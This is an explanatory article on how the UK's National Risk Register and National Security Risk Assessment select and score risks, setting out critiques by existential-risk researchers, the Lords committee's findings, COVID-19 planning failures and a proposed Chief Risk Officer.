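# Existential-risk researchers' case for putting catastrophic AI risks in national risk registers

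## What is a national risk register, and who says the UK's is incomplete?

A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it plans for, with estimates of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. The UK has two versions. The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is an internal, classified document compiled by the Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates the rest of government. Other ministries use it, as do local resilience forums, where emergency services, councils and others plan together for their area. The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version. The current edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It is written for people who prepare for emergencies as part of their work in businesses, charities and the public sector.

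Since 2020, researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and a few allies have argued that the process used to produce both documents screens out disasters that are rare, unfamiliar or very large. In their field, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. The broader term "global catastrophic risk" covers the risk of harm on a worldwide scale, such as millions of deaths.

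### How a risk gets onto the register

Failure of water infrastructure, with loss of drinking water, is number 38 in the 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register. Like every entry, it has an owner, which is a department or other public body whose officials assess the risk. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) is the fullest public account of the steps that follow, and the 2026 edition keeps the same outline.

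Water supplies can fail in many ways, from one town losing pressure for an afternoon to a whole region going dry for weeks, and nobody can score all of them. The owner therefore writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after highly unlikely variations are excluded. The Cabinet Office excludes those variations to keep planning proportionate. All the numbers that follow refer to this scenario, so the likelihood in the register is the chance of one severe, specified failure happening at least once in the period. Lesser water cuts do not count towards it. The owner can write more than one scenario if two versions of a risk would need different plans, which is why flooding has separate entries for the coast, rivers and surface water.

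Departments have a good deal of freedom at this stage. Internal guidance for an earlier NSRA, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), shows that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that then ran the process, encouraged owners to define the scenario with experts. It suggested people ranging from the department's own chief scientific adviser to academics outside government. But it said only that owners "may" consult them, where appropriate, so a department that preferred its own advice could mostly rely on it.

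Officials then score likelihood. For accidents and natural hazards, they estimate the percentage chance of the scenario over the next five years and convert it into a score from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%), with bands of 0.2–1%, 1–5% and 5–25% in between. The chart in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) shows water failure in the 5–25% band. For malicious risks, the window is two years because such threats can change much faster, and analysts reach a percentage by weighing an attacker's intent against the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability. The 2026 edition adds a malicious risk, a cyber attack on water infrastructure.

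The different time windows make the scores slightly less comparable than they look. A 5–25% chance over five years is roughly 1–6% a year, while the same band over two years is roughly 2.5–13% a year. The difference probably matters little in practice because the bands are so wide.

For impact, the owner scores the scenario from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international relations and the environment. These combine into one overall score from 1 ("minor") to 5 ("catastrophic"). Water failure moved up to 5 in 2026, after further analysis suggested it would harm essential services much more than officials had expected. The scores mainly reflect harm inside the UK, even for a disaster that starts abroad and kills millions of people there.

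Panels of specialists from government, industry, academia, charities and local bodies then review the assessment. For the 2022 NSRA, the Cabinet Office set up groups by theme, such as cyber, and by type of impact, and asked them to identify uncertainties and help resolve inconsistent impact scores. The finished entry appears as a point on the risk matrix, a five-by-five grid of likelihood against impact. In the 2023 edition, each risk also had its own chart, where lines extending from the point showed how uncertain the assessors were. On the 2026 matrix, water failure is in the same square as a future pandemic.

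The 2026 edition has 95 entries, of which 87 stand alone and 8 are linked scenarios. The Cabinet Office does not claim that the list is complete. It describes the NSRA as a representative range of risks, and says that preparing for these should also prepare the country for others with the same consequences, whatever the cause. For example, a hospital needs backup power whether a storm or a hacker took down the grid. Anyone who calls the register incomplete therefore has to show not only that a disaster is missing, but also that its consequences are unlike those of anything on the list, or so much larger that the existing preparations would not be enough.

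### What the government leaves out on purpose

The register scores only acute risks, which are discrete, time-bound events that need an emergency response, such as a major fire, a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are long-term problems that gradually damage the economy, security or way of life. The 2020 register included some of them. The government dropped chronic risks from the 2022 NSRA and the next public register, and in 2025 it published a separate assessment of 26 of them, the *Chronic risks analysis*. It classes climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of artificial intelligence as chronic. The two categories aren't fully separate, since risk owners must now show how chronic risks interact with acute ones and make them worse, as climate change does with floods.

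Secrecy explains other gaps. In the 2026 guide, the government acknowledges that it does not publish some highly sensitive areas, or does not list them individually. In the 2023 edition, it also merged some of the most sensitive risks into themed groups and plotted each group at its members' average score, so a group's position may not match that of any single risk in it. A disaster's absence from the NRR therefore doesn't show that the NSRA omits it too. The contents can also change between editions, and the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) records that officials now reassess risks more often than they used to. This makes testimony from people who have worked on the NSRA more valuable, and the critics' case relies heavily on it.

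### The critics and their evidence

In *Are we ready?*, published in November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee described the government as apparently complacent and the country as underprepared. Its main complaint about existing plans was that they deal with one emergency at a time, when several might strike together. The CSER researchers have a narrower complaint about an earlier step. They think the risk assessment itself misses certain risks, in which case departments may never write plans for them.

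Sam Hilton wrote or co-wrote all three documents that make this case. Hilton spent five years as a civil service policy adviser, leading the team responsible for civil nuclear safety policy and working on financial stability at the Treasury, before becoming a research affiliate at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In July 2020 Hilton, Toby Ord and Haydn Belfield, as researchers at CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a submission to a House of Commons committee that was asking how ready the country was for future outbreaks. Ord, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk. Belfield was an academic project manager at CSER.

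Hilton then developed the submission into a paper with Caroline Baylon, another affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose background is in foresight and cybersecurity. CSER's *Risk management in the UK* came out in November 2020. In February 2021 Hilton submitted a further version, *Written evidence*, to a House of Lords committee on risk planning. It drew mostly on the paper and added some points about the newly published 2020 register.

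These are three versions of one study, so their agreement adds little evidence. The study draws on interviews with twelve current and former civil servants, desk research, conversations with academic and industry experts, and comparisons with other countries and private firms. The interviewees came from institutions including the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence and Public Health England, and most gave their interviews in 2019.

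The officials described the process in 2019, before the pandemic. Their complaints about short-term thinking are more credible because they weren't trying to explain the pandemic away, but they also couldn't comment on how it went. The authors drew the link between the flaws their interviewees described and the events of 2020, and Hilton acknowledges that they did so with hindsight.

Twelve insiders are also a small sample. They can show that a problem exists in the parts of government they know, but not how common it is elsewhere, and people willing to discuss bad risk management with researchers may well be the ones who have noticed some. Hilton was also not a neutral observer. Hilton says the paper took shape alongside work for Lord Martin Rees, the astronomer and co-founder of CSER, on persuading the Lords to set up the committee that later took the evidence.

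The tone softened as the study went on. In July 2020 Hilton, Ord and Belfield called the NSRA process "not fit for purpose". By November Hilton and Baylon were presenting its shortcomings as opportunities for improvement and rating UK practice as good by international standards, and in February 2021 Hilton called the UK's risk assessment "very good" compared with other countries'. Their views changed less than this wording suggests. Even in July, Hilton, Ord and Belfield thought the UK did reasonably well against other states, but they also thought that governments in general manage risk poorly and that the UK was behind the best private firms. A good international ranking was therefore weak reassurance in their view.

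The central claim hardly changed. In July the authors argued that officials disregard novel, future and improbable risks. From November they referred instead to high-uncertainty risks, meaning those whose likelihood is hard to estimate, whether or not it is low. Their main institutional proposal throughout was a Chief Risk Officer, a senior official partly independent of ministers who would oversee risk assessment and hold departments to account for their plans.

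The paper carries a disclaimer that its opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect CSER's views.

### The parliamentary group

The All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations often appears alongside CSER in this debate. APPGs are groups of MPs and peers who meet to discuss a shared interest. Parliament recognises them but gives them no formal powers or funding, and charities or companies pay for many of the active ones. Cambridge students created this one in October 2017 with CSER's support, and Lord Rees was an early member. Its stated purpose, according to its *Aims*, is to counter political short-termism, which can lead Parliament to neglect subjects like climate change, public health trends, and catastrophic and existential risks.

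Students and volunteers ran the group until March 2019, when Hilton and Baylon took over as its secretariat, the staff who organise events and brief members. By June 2021 it had 108 parliamentarians on its list.

The same two people ran the group and wrote the paper on risk management, but Brian and Hilton (2021) distinguish the group's work from the paper in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, which was written partly for the group's funders. Hilton and Baylon did the research as CSER affiliates, with additional money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable funder that also supported the group. The group's role was to launch the paper to parliamentarians in February 2021. In practice the two were less separate. Some of the paper's evidence came from the group's own inquiry into long-term policymaking, and the group's Labour chair, Bambos Charalambous, wrote one of the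 two forewords. The group also lists the paper on its website, in the APPG for Future Generations' *Our research*.

The group's statement of aims raises catastrophic risk only in general terms and does not mention risk registers. The closest one of its officers has come to a position on registers is a May 2021 speech, partly drafted by the secretariat, by Wera Hobhouse, an MP and vice-chair of the group. Hobhouse called for a national risk assessment after every general election that would look 25 years ahead. That is a much longer horizon than the NSRA's, but Hobhouse was arguing for a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill. The detailed criticism of how officials select and score risks comes from Hilton and co-authors.

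Brian and Hilton credited the paper with helping to bring about the government's March 2021 commitment to review its approach to risk assessment, though they thought there was a decent chance that this would have happened anyway. Baylon became the group's main organiser in 2022 but had to stop in early 2024, and there was no steady funding to hire cover. The group lost its registration that March. It registered again and resumed events in November 2025, with Baylon's support. Hilton has left the group entirely, according to *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, which Hilton published the following month.

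## Which rules keep rare and unfamiliar disasters off the register?

Hilton and colleagues criticised four features of the NSRA: a short time horizon, a minimum likelihood for entry, a reliance on recent events, and an impact scale that stops at 5. By 2026 the government had partly reversed the short time horizon but kept the limit on the impact scale. The status of the minimum likelihood is unclear because the government's guide to the 2026 register gives no figure for it. The reliance on recent events was always more a habit than a written rule.

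### The time horizon

Until 2019 officials assessed risks over the next five years and included some longer-term material. They then shortened the window to two years and removed much of the long-term thinking, according to parliamentary research that Hilton cites. This excluded emerging risks, which are unlikely in the next couple of years but more likely later. Hilton's example is disinformation, which had been growing for some time but entered the register only in 2020, after it led to attacks on 5G infrastructure.

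Shortening the window makes little difference to the ranking of hazards with a steady yearly chance. Going from five years to two makes a severe storm and a severe earthquake look less likely by about the same proportion, so their order stays the same. The window matters for growing risks. Suppose a new technology can't cause a certain kind of accident for the next three years but has a 10% chance of causing one in the fourth. A five-year assessment would put that accident in the second-highest likelihood band, while a two-year assessment would give it no chance of happening.

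The House of Lords committee that took Hilton's evidence heard arguments for and against a two-year outlook. In its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), Roger Hargreaves, director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended the two-year outlook on the grounds that longer-range forecasts are more uncertain. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

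Officials have since gone back to looking five years ahead for everything except malicious risks. The UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) defends the exception on the grounds that uncertainty about attackers becomes unacceptably high beyond two years. That is a fair point about forecasting, but it means officials still look only two years ahead for new weapons and methods of attack, where long warning may be most useful.

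Five years is also short compared with the period set by a 2022 US law, which requires an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. RAND (2024) carried out the assessment, which covers artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

### The likelihood cut-off

According to Hilton, the NSRA listed only risks more likely than a 1-in-100,000-year scenario. Officials considered rarer risks, including some that could kill millions of people in the UK, but left them out of the finished document. Hilton thinks the country could prepare for some of these quite cheaply. One example, right at the threshold, is a supervolcano that stops food production worldwide. Hilton cites research by Denkenberger and Pearce on feeding people after such a disaster, and suggests stockpiling mushroom spores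 and bacteria that can live off wood and then be eaten.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one disaster has a 1-in-200,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 30 million people, while another has a 1-in-100 chance each year and would kill 1,000. Multiplying the chance by the deaths gives an expected toll of 150 deaths a year for the first and 10 for the second. The first is 15 times worse on this measure, but only the second passes the cut-off.

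Hilton also calls the threshold inconsistent with how carefully the UK manages other risks, citing the safety regulator's 1992 guidance that operators of nuclear power stations should keep the risk of death to any one member of the public below 1 in 100,000 a year. I think this comparison is weaker than it looks.

If a disaster is rarer than 1 in 100,000 a year, each person's yearly risk of dying in it is also below that figure, so it would meet the nuclear standard. The better argument is that a standard written for one person's risk doesn't account for whether a disaster would kill one person or millions at once.

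A cut-off also works only if officials can estimate likelihood well enough to apply it. If their best guess is 1 in 200,000 but could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure might be 1 in 20,000, which is well above the cut-off. This is why the critics later stressed high-uncertainty risks.

It is unclear whether the cut-off still applies. The lowest likelihood band in the UK Government's guide to the 2026 register is "below 0.2%" over five years, or about 1 in 2,500 a year, and the guide gives no lower limit. The classified assessment may still have one. Even if it doesn't, using reasonable worst-case scenarios still screens risks by likelihood to some extent.

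### Recent events

Volcanic ash is the critics' best example of officials considering only the recent past. In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed about 300 airports in 12 European countries, disrupted travel for 7 million passengers and cost airlines $1.7 billion. Neither the 2008 nor the 2010 register mentioned volcanoes. Sir John Beddington, the chief scientific adviser at the time, told the House of Lords committee that "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanoes in Iceland". Officials added ash to the national assessment in 2012. Hilton points out that there was already good evidence from the 1700s that such an event was likely. The best-known case is the 1783 eruption of Laki, also in Iceland.

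Hilton's two complaints need different remedies. For volcanoes, the remedy is to use a longer record. No record is long enough for new technologies, so Hilton recommends techniques such as tabletop exercises and red teaming, where a group tries to find flaws in a plan or an assessment. Very large disasters have a further problem, which researchers call the anthropic shadow. People can only look back on a history that humanity survived, so the record tends to understate how often events that could end humanity occur.

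The Cabinet Office's published method has no rule favouring recent events, and it mentions modelling and expert analysis as well as data. But several changes in the 2026 edition follow recent news. The UK Government links the new entry on digital resilience failure to the global IT outage of July 2024, and its revised power-outage entry draws on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Learning from events is reasonable, but the worry is that officials may overlook disasters that no recent event has brought to their attention.

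### The capped impact scale

The fatality scale in Hilton's 2021 evidence runs from 1–8 deaths at level 1 to more than 1,000 at level 5, and each upper limit is five times the previous one. The table continues this pattern past level 5 for illustration, but the extra levels aren't part of any official scale.

| Level on the extended scale | Deaths | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1 |
| 2 | 9–40 | 2 |
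| 3 | 41–200 | 3 |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,001–5,000 | 5 |
| 6 | 5,001–25,000 | 5 |
| 7 | 25,001–125,000 | 5 |
| 8 | 125,001–625,000 | 5 |
| 9 | 625,001–3,125,000 | 5 |

A disaster that kills a million people would be at level 9, but it is scored 5, the same as one that kills just over a thousand. The imaginary disaster with 30 million deaths would be at level 11. Hilton applies the same reasoning to financial costs and puts the 2008–09 financial crisis, which cost more than £1 trillion, at about 7.

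The scales are also hard to compare. The economic scale rises tenfold per level, while the fatality scale rises fivefold. At the boundary between levels 1 and 2, 8 deaths count the same as a £10 million loss, or £1.25 million per death. At the boundary between levels 4 and 5, 1,000 deaths count the same as a £10 billion loss, or £10 million per death. The shift seems unintended, and it supports Hilton's doubt about whether a 5 on one dimension means the same as a 5 on another.

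The cap remains in 2026. The definitions of the lower levels also seem unchanged, since "moderate" (level 3) still covers up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

The harm the cap does depends on how people use the matrix. Hilton accepts that officials don't actively ignore disasters beyond level 5. Officials also compile a separate set of planning assumptions, which give planners more information than a score by recording the largest plausible scale and duration of the consequences that many risks share. The cap is more likely to mislead a minister who glances at the matrix to see what matters most. Vallance warned the Lords committee against using the matrix that way.

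### How far the ranking depends on assumptions

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson tested how sensitive these rankings are in a paper published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in March 2023. They invented six risks, labelled A to F, with different probabilities and consequences, and ranked them by expected deaths. Then they varied the assumptions:

- the scenario, either a challenging one or the worst case
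- the time horizon, either one year or 50 years
- the discount rate, which reduces the weight of future harm, at either 0% or 3% a year
- the decision rule, which turns the estimates into an order of priority.

The order of priority changed in seven of the eight analyses. The discount rate alone could cause such a change, because at 3% a death 50 years from now counts for about 23% of a death today, which lowers the priority of any risk whose harm mostly comes late.

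Boyd and Wilson's result shows that an official ranking can depend on choices that most readers never see. They made up the six risks, so it doesn't show how often a real register would change order. Their example also shows a weakness in the matrix itself, because three of the risks end up close together in the top-priority corner although one has 20 times the expected deaths of another.

Boyd and Wilson looked at five national risk assessments and drew on Kevin Kohler's separate review of nine. The assessments appeared to include few or no global catastrophic risks. Norway's mentions in one sentence that a large eruption could cool the earth by several degrees, but doesn't discuss how that would affect the rest of the world. The British and Swiss assessments cover volcanoes but leave out an eruption on the scale of Tambora in 1815, which could devastate agriculture worldwide. Boyd and Wilson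 put the chance of one somewhere in the world at 1 in 625, apparently per year. That is about 0.8% over five years, far above the old UK cut-off, so the cut-off can't explain why the British assessment omits it. Officials probably omitted it because they based the British entry on the 2010 eruption.

Boyd and Wilson claim that several existential risks have a higher expected toll than any risk national assessments commonly include. They say this holds over a single year and counting only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority. They think longtermist arguments may make it harder to get these risks onto the agenda. But their claim about expected tolls depends on probabilities they admit are highly uncertain.

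### The Lords committee and the government's reply

*Preparing for Extreme Risks* reached conclusions close to the critics' own. It found that the risk assessment process was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks, that officials cannot accurately quantify the likelihood of many risks, and that the matrix could create "a false sense of confidence". This support isn't fully independent, because Lord Rees sat on the committee that produced the report and Hilton had worked to get it created. However, the committee heard from 85 witnesses, including several current and former chief scientific advisers, and its members read a classified version of the NSRA to check their conclusions.

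The House of Lords committee did not simply ask for a longer list. It thought that the NSRA was already too long, and that trying to be exhaustive made it less useful for planning. It wanted officials to organise the document around common consequences, with a short additional list of very high-consequence risks. It also asked for:

- a second matrix that plots impact against vulnerability
- several scenarios for risks that could unfold in different ways
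- a five-year horizon, plus a 15-year assessment for low-likelihood, chronic and especially significant risks
- publication of everything that would not directly endanger national security.

In March 2022 the UK Government agreed with this recommendation in principle and accepted many of its parts. Officials would add scenarios where these reduced uncertainty, look up to five years ahead where they could, update risks continuously and assess chronic risks separately. The government promised only to consider a more focused approach to vulnerability, and to show more clearly how existing assessments took it into account. It did not adopt the 15-year assessment. The committee's list of changes to the NSRA did not include a longer impact scale or an end to the likelihood cut-off, and the government offered neither.

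### Are very small probabilities too speculative to use?

A defender of the register could accept most of this and still object to ranking risks by expected deaths. In the illustration above, the rarer disaster comes out 15 times worse because its assumed probability is 1 in 200,000. If the true probability were 1 in 3 million, the two disasters would tie, and no historical record could show which figure was right. When the possible death toll is in the millions, almost any guess at the probability will put a risk near the top of the list, so whoever makes the guess has a lot of influence over the ranking.

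Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, make a related criticism of existential-risk research as a whole. They argue that the field relies on one approach whose moral assumptions don't represent most people's, and that this approach is too flawed and risky to depend on. In a later book version, they ask how researchers can keep their own assumptions out of analyses that may affect people with different values, and how to compare risks backed by very different amounts of evidence. Boyd and Wilson's experiment partly supports them, since it shows how much results depend on choices like the discount rate.

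This is a good argument against ranking risks by expected deaths, but a much weaker one for leaving risks out, because officials need an equally speculative estimate to say that a risk falls below a cut-off. They also already include risks whose estimates are very unstable. Wilson and Boyd cite Switzerland's estimate for one size of solar storm, which went from 1 in 80 a year in 2015 to 1 in 1,700 in 2020. Officials could avoid the problem by admitting risks based on impact alone, as the European Commission recommends for any risk, however rare, that could cost more than 0.6% of gross national income.

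The critics' main alternative is to assess vulnerability instead of likelihood, by asking how bad a disaster could be and how well the country could cope with it. Hilton says private firms are moving in this direction and that it avoids arguments about time horizons. Infrastructure shows how it might work. Jim Hall, an engineering professor, told the House of Lords committee about an analysis for the Environment Agency which found that 15% of the country's homes are at risk of flooding, but 60% depend on infrastructure that is itself at risk. Planners can act on that without knowing the probability of any particular flood.

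Vulnerability can't completely replace likelihood, though. The country is vulnerable to far more imaginable disasters than it can prepare for, and choosing among them requires some judgement about which are likely. Hilton, Ord and Belfield themselves said in their 2020 evidence that it was unclear how well the method would suit a whole country. It probably works best for weaknesses that many disasters would expose, and less well for a disaster that needs its own preparations.

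Officials can also show how good the evidence for each risk is. Hilton recommended giving each risk a numerical probability and a score for the quality of the evidence, an idea from a 2012 government review. By 2023 the Cabinet Office had adopted something close to this, giving likelihood and impact scores confidence ratings based partly on evidence quality. Better methods for collecting expert opinion would also help. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a paper on ice sheets and sea-level rise, points out that analysts of nuclear accidents and volcanoes have always lacked data. They have responded by checking how accurate experts' probability estimates are and giving more weight to the experts who do best. An expert who does well on checkable questions may still be wrong about a 1-in-200,000 event, but this method is better than relying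 on untested guesses.

Outside review is a check on the people making the estimates. Switzerland sends its assessment to the Paul Scherrer Institute, a research centre, for a second opinion, and Norway consults widely. In January 2021, the UK's Civil Contingencies Secretariat commissioned the external review of the NSRA's method that became the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*. But reviewers bring their own assumptions, and so do the critics. When Hilton, Ord and Belfield asked the government to make more use of outside experts, they mentioned their own two institutions as sources of high-quality research.

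Boyd and Wilson propose an open online tool through which the public would debate first the assumptions, then the evidence and only then the priorities. Cremer and Kemp also want deliberative democratic processes. Hargreaves told the Lords committee that the government could not "just open the floodgates" to everyone with a passing interest. Secrecy would also limit any consultation. The public has a good claim to decide how far ahead the government should look and how much weight future deaths should get, since these are questions about values. Consultation would help much less in deciding whether the chance of a disaster is 1 in 200,000 or 1 in 3 million.

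## What does COVID-19 show about risk registers?

The 2017 National Risk Register had two entries that could have covered a disease like COVID-19. Officials ranked pandemic influenza as the biggest risk that didn't involve a deliberate attack. They listed emerging infectious diseases separately and thought an outbreak might make several thousand people ill and cause "up to 100 fatalities". By June 2023, official figures put UK deaths involving COVID-19 at more than 225,000.

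COVID-19 showed two separate failures in the UK. Officials wrote a bad register entry for new diseases, and they prepared badly for influenza, which they had put at the top of the list. When the House of Lords committee on risk planning reported in 2021, its chair, Lord Arbuthnot, said that before COVID-19 the country knew a pandemic "was among the top risks", according to WiredGov. In the same statement, which also appears in Counter Terror Business' *UK’s risk management system is deficient and too inflexible*, he said the government had been advised to expect up to 100 deaths from a coronavirus pandemic. The entry actually described an outbreak that officials expected to stay small, not a pandemic. A better register would fix the bad entry, but it might do little to improve preparation.

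### The entry for new diseases

The public figures came from internal assessments. *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), presents these assessments side by side. "Casualties" here means people who fall ill but survive.

| Internal assessment | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths, half the population as casualties | 200 deaths, 2,000 casualties |
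| 2016 | 750,000 deaths, 30 million casualties | 101–1,000 deaths, 2,000–10,000 casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths, 32.8 million casualties | 200 deaths, 2,000 casualties |

The "up to 100" in the 2017 register was lower even than the bottom of the internal range from the year before.

The small numbers came from SARS, a coronavirus that spread to several countries in 2002 and 2003. In the 2014 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has published, officials assumed 2,000 cases and a fatality rate of up to 10%, which gives 200 deaths. SARS did kill about one in ten people who caught it, but there were only 8,096 known cases worldwide. COVID-19 killed roughly 1% of those infected and reached almost everyone. In a later version of the scenario (published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023), officials acknowledged that new airborne diseases could keep spreading between people, but they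 never reflected this in the numbers.

In 2013 the Department of Health's expert committee on dangerous pathogens advised that a new respiratory disease was "likely" but that nobody could yet estimate its impact. The department estimated the impact anyway, and its estimate was low. This is good evidence for the critics' complaint that the register handles highly uncertain risks badly.

COVID-19 is poor evidence for the researchers' complaint about the likelihood cut-off. Hallett confirms that the cut-off existed, but a coronavirus pandemic was far too likely to fall below it. COVID-19 wasn't too large for the register either, since it killed less than a third as many people as in the influenza scenario. Officials had separate categories for huge pandemics and new diseases, and didn't allow for a disease that belonged in both.

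Hilton, Ord and Belfield cite several warnings that predate the 2017 register, including a 2016 World Economic Forum report that a disease like SARS could kill tens of millions of people. AIDS, also once a new disease, had killed about 25,000 people in the UK, although over decades. But every respiratory pandemic of the twentieth century was influenza, and experts across the Western world considered influenza the greatest danger. The civil servants Hilton and Baylon interviewed thought the 2017 estimates were justifiable on the evidence of the time. Hallett accepts that influenza deserved priority but rejects the claim by several witnesses and departments that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. SARS and MERS, a related disease first identified in 2012, had already shown that new coronaviruses could infect and kill people.

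### Worst cases that someone could plan for

The critics also think that officials chose worst cases partly by asking what the country could cope with. Their main evidence is the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson's 2011 testimony to a House of Commons committee. Ferguson said the real worst case was a bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those who caught it, but that planners felt this was "almost unpreparable for". They used the Spanish flu of 1918 instead, because it was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for" and reasonable in cost.

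If bird flu with that fatality rate made 30 million people ill, as the 2016 influenza scenario assumed, it would kill 18 million of them instead of 750,000. Planning for a manageable scenario is sensible, but the scenarios are also used in the register to compare the size of risks. A minister who reads "worst case" will probably take it to mean the worst that could plausibly happen, and won't know that planners left out a far worse scenario because they had no way to respond to it.

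But Ferguson's testimony explains less about COVID-19 than the critics suggest. They list this habit among the causes of the "up to 100" figure, but that figure came from SARS data, and the scenario Ferguson was discussing was still more than three times as deadly as COVID-19. The testimony does show that planners knew a much larger disaster was possible and left it out, which matters more to anyone worried about existential risk than the error about coronaviruses.

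Hilton, Ord and Belfield would have sorted diseases by how far they spread and how often they kill:

- a highly infectious disease that nobody can contain, with a low but significant fatality rate, like the 1918 flu
- a less infectious disease that health services can contain, with a high fatality rate, like SARS or Ebola
- a highly infectious disease with a high fatality rate, like the Black Death.

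COVID-19 fits the first description, and would have even if it had been a flu rather than a coronavirus. The authors knew of no government preparation for a disease like the Black Death, although they allowed that some might exist in secret.

They also recommended writing two worst-case scenarios for each risk, as some private firms do. The first would describe the damage if nobody tried to reduce it, so that officials can compare risks. The second would describe the damage left after the planned measures, so that ministers can see how much harm they are accepting. This might have helped with influenza, because writing the second scenario would have forced someone to ask how to slow the disease.

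### The risk at the top of the list

Influenza had everything that existential-risk researchers want for their own subjects: the top ranking, a public entry and a long, detailed strategy, published in 2011. That strategy had no discussion of lockdowns and offered little for reducing spread beyond isolating the ill and possibly closing schools. Hallett found that the government "virtually abandoned" it when first faced with COVID-19.

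Some of this followed from how officials had described the risk. The influenza scenario mostly left out the effect of measures against the disease, and John Edmunds, an infectious-disease modeller, told the Inquiry that this was why planners concentrated on coping with mass illness instead of preventing it. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, said it was a failure of "doctrine" to assume that nothing could reduce the toll. Sir Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, agreed only in part, because a country also needs a plan for when prevention fails.

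Other failures had nothing to do with the scenario. Instead of stockpiling protective equipment, the government had arranged "just in time" contracts, under which suppliers would deliver when the need arose. These contracts failed once the whole world wanted the same masks and gowns. An influenza pandemic would have caused the same rush, so a perfect entry for coronaviruses wouldn't have helped.

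Hallett's most striking example is a national SARS plan that may never have existed. Between 2008 and 2019, the UK's risk assessments repeatedly said that the Department of Health had such a plan, but the government didn't produce one when the Inquiry asked for it. The Inquiry received only a 2003 interim plan, which the Health Protection Agency had written for its own response, and a 2014 MERS plan for internal use at Public Health England. It seems that for more than a decade nobody at the centre of government asked to see the plan that the assessments relied on.

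This fits the critics' finding that no central body checked whether departments' plans were adequate. The Inquiry is much stronger evidence than their twelve interviews because it obtained more than 200 witness statements, called 68 witnesses and could compel people to produce documents. It also found too much reliance on a single scenario, too little outside challenge and a poor connection between assessing risks and planning for them.

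Too little money and too few staff were also part of the problem. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that the Secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity" to work through several pandemic scenarios. Hilton and co-authors counted 94 staff there, compared with 330 at the Swiss equivalent and 670 at the Norwegian one, although these agencies don't all do the same work.

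This is a problem for anyone who mainly wants a longer register. Officials had considered influenza the leading civil risk since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, yet they had no workable plan when a similar disease arrived. A new entry for supervolcanoes might achieve even less, because no department routinely deals with them and no recent disaster keeps ministers interested.

### The Chief Risk Officer

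The critics argue that someone must also make departments act. They propose that government adopt the "three lines of defence" system used by private firms. Departments would manage their own risks, a Chief Risk Officer would check that they did so properly, and auditors outside the normal chain of command would check the whole system.

Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk*, costed a small version at £8.26 million. Of this, £4.12 million a year would pay for:

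- eight units inside departments, with two to six civil servants each, including one for AI
- a Chief Risk Officer and supporting office, with power to assign risks to ministers and hold them to account
- a legally independent National Extreme Risks Institute with a staff of 13.

The other £4.14 million is a fund for improvements. Ord calls it annual in one place but says in another that it pays for "initial changes", so the proposal could cost either £4.12 million or £8.26 million a year after the first year. Either amount is less than 2% of the £460 million for pandemic preparedness and health protection that the government announced in its autumn 2024 budget. But the money would mostly pay for supervision. Stockpiles and vaccines would cost extra, and much of the Chief Risk Officer's job would be persuading ministers to pay for them.

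If the proposed system had been in place by 2020, a Chief Risk Officer who asked for the SARS plan would probably have discovered that it was missing, and an auditor might well have questioned the equipment contracts. It is less clear that either would have corrected the scenario for new diseases, since they would have consulted many of the same experts. The new bodies' independence is also questionable. In *Three lines of defence*, Ord gave the House of Lords committee an earlier version of the proposal, with a Deputy National Security Adviser in place of the Chief Risk Officer. He said that about 20 experts had expressed interest in working in the new bodies and that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million. Under that arrangement, existential-risk researchers could have helped decide which of their own concerns the government took seriously.

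Support for the general idea has come from well outside that field. Professional Security's *government criticised for risk approach* reports that the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found nobody in government was responsible for making sure all departments were prepared. The Institute for Government, a think tank, has recommended a modified three-lines model. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* says Hallett wanted an independent statutory body to advise on emergencies and called this the most important of the Inquiry's ten recommendations.

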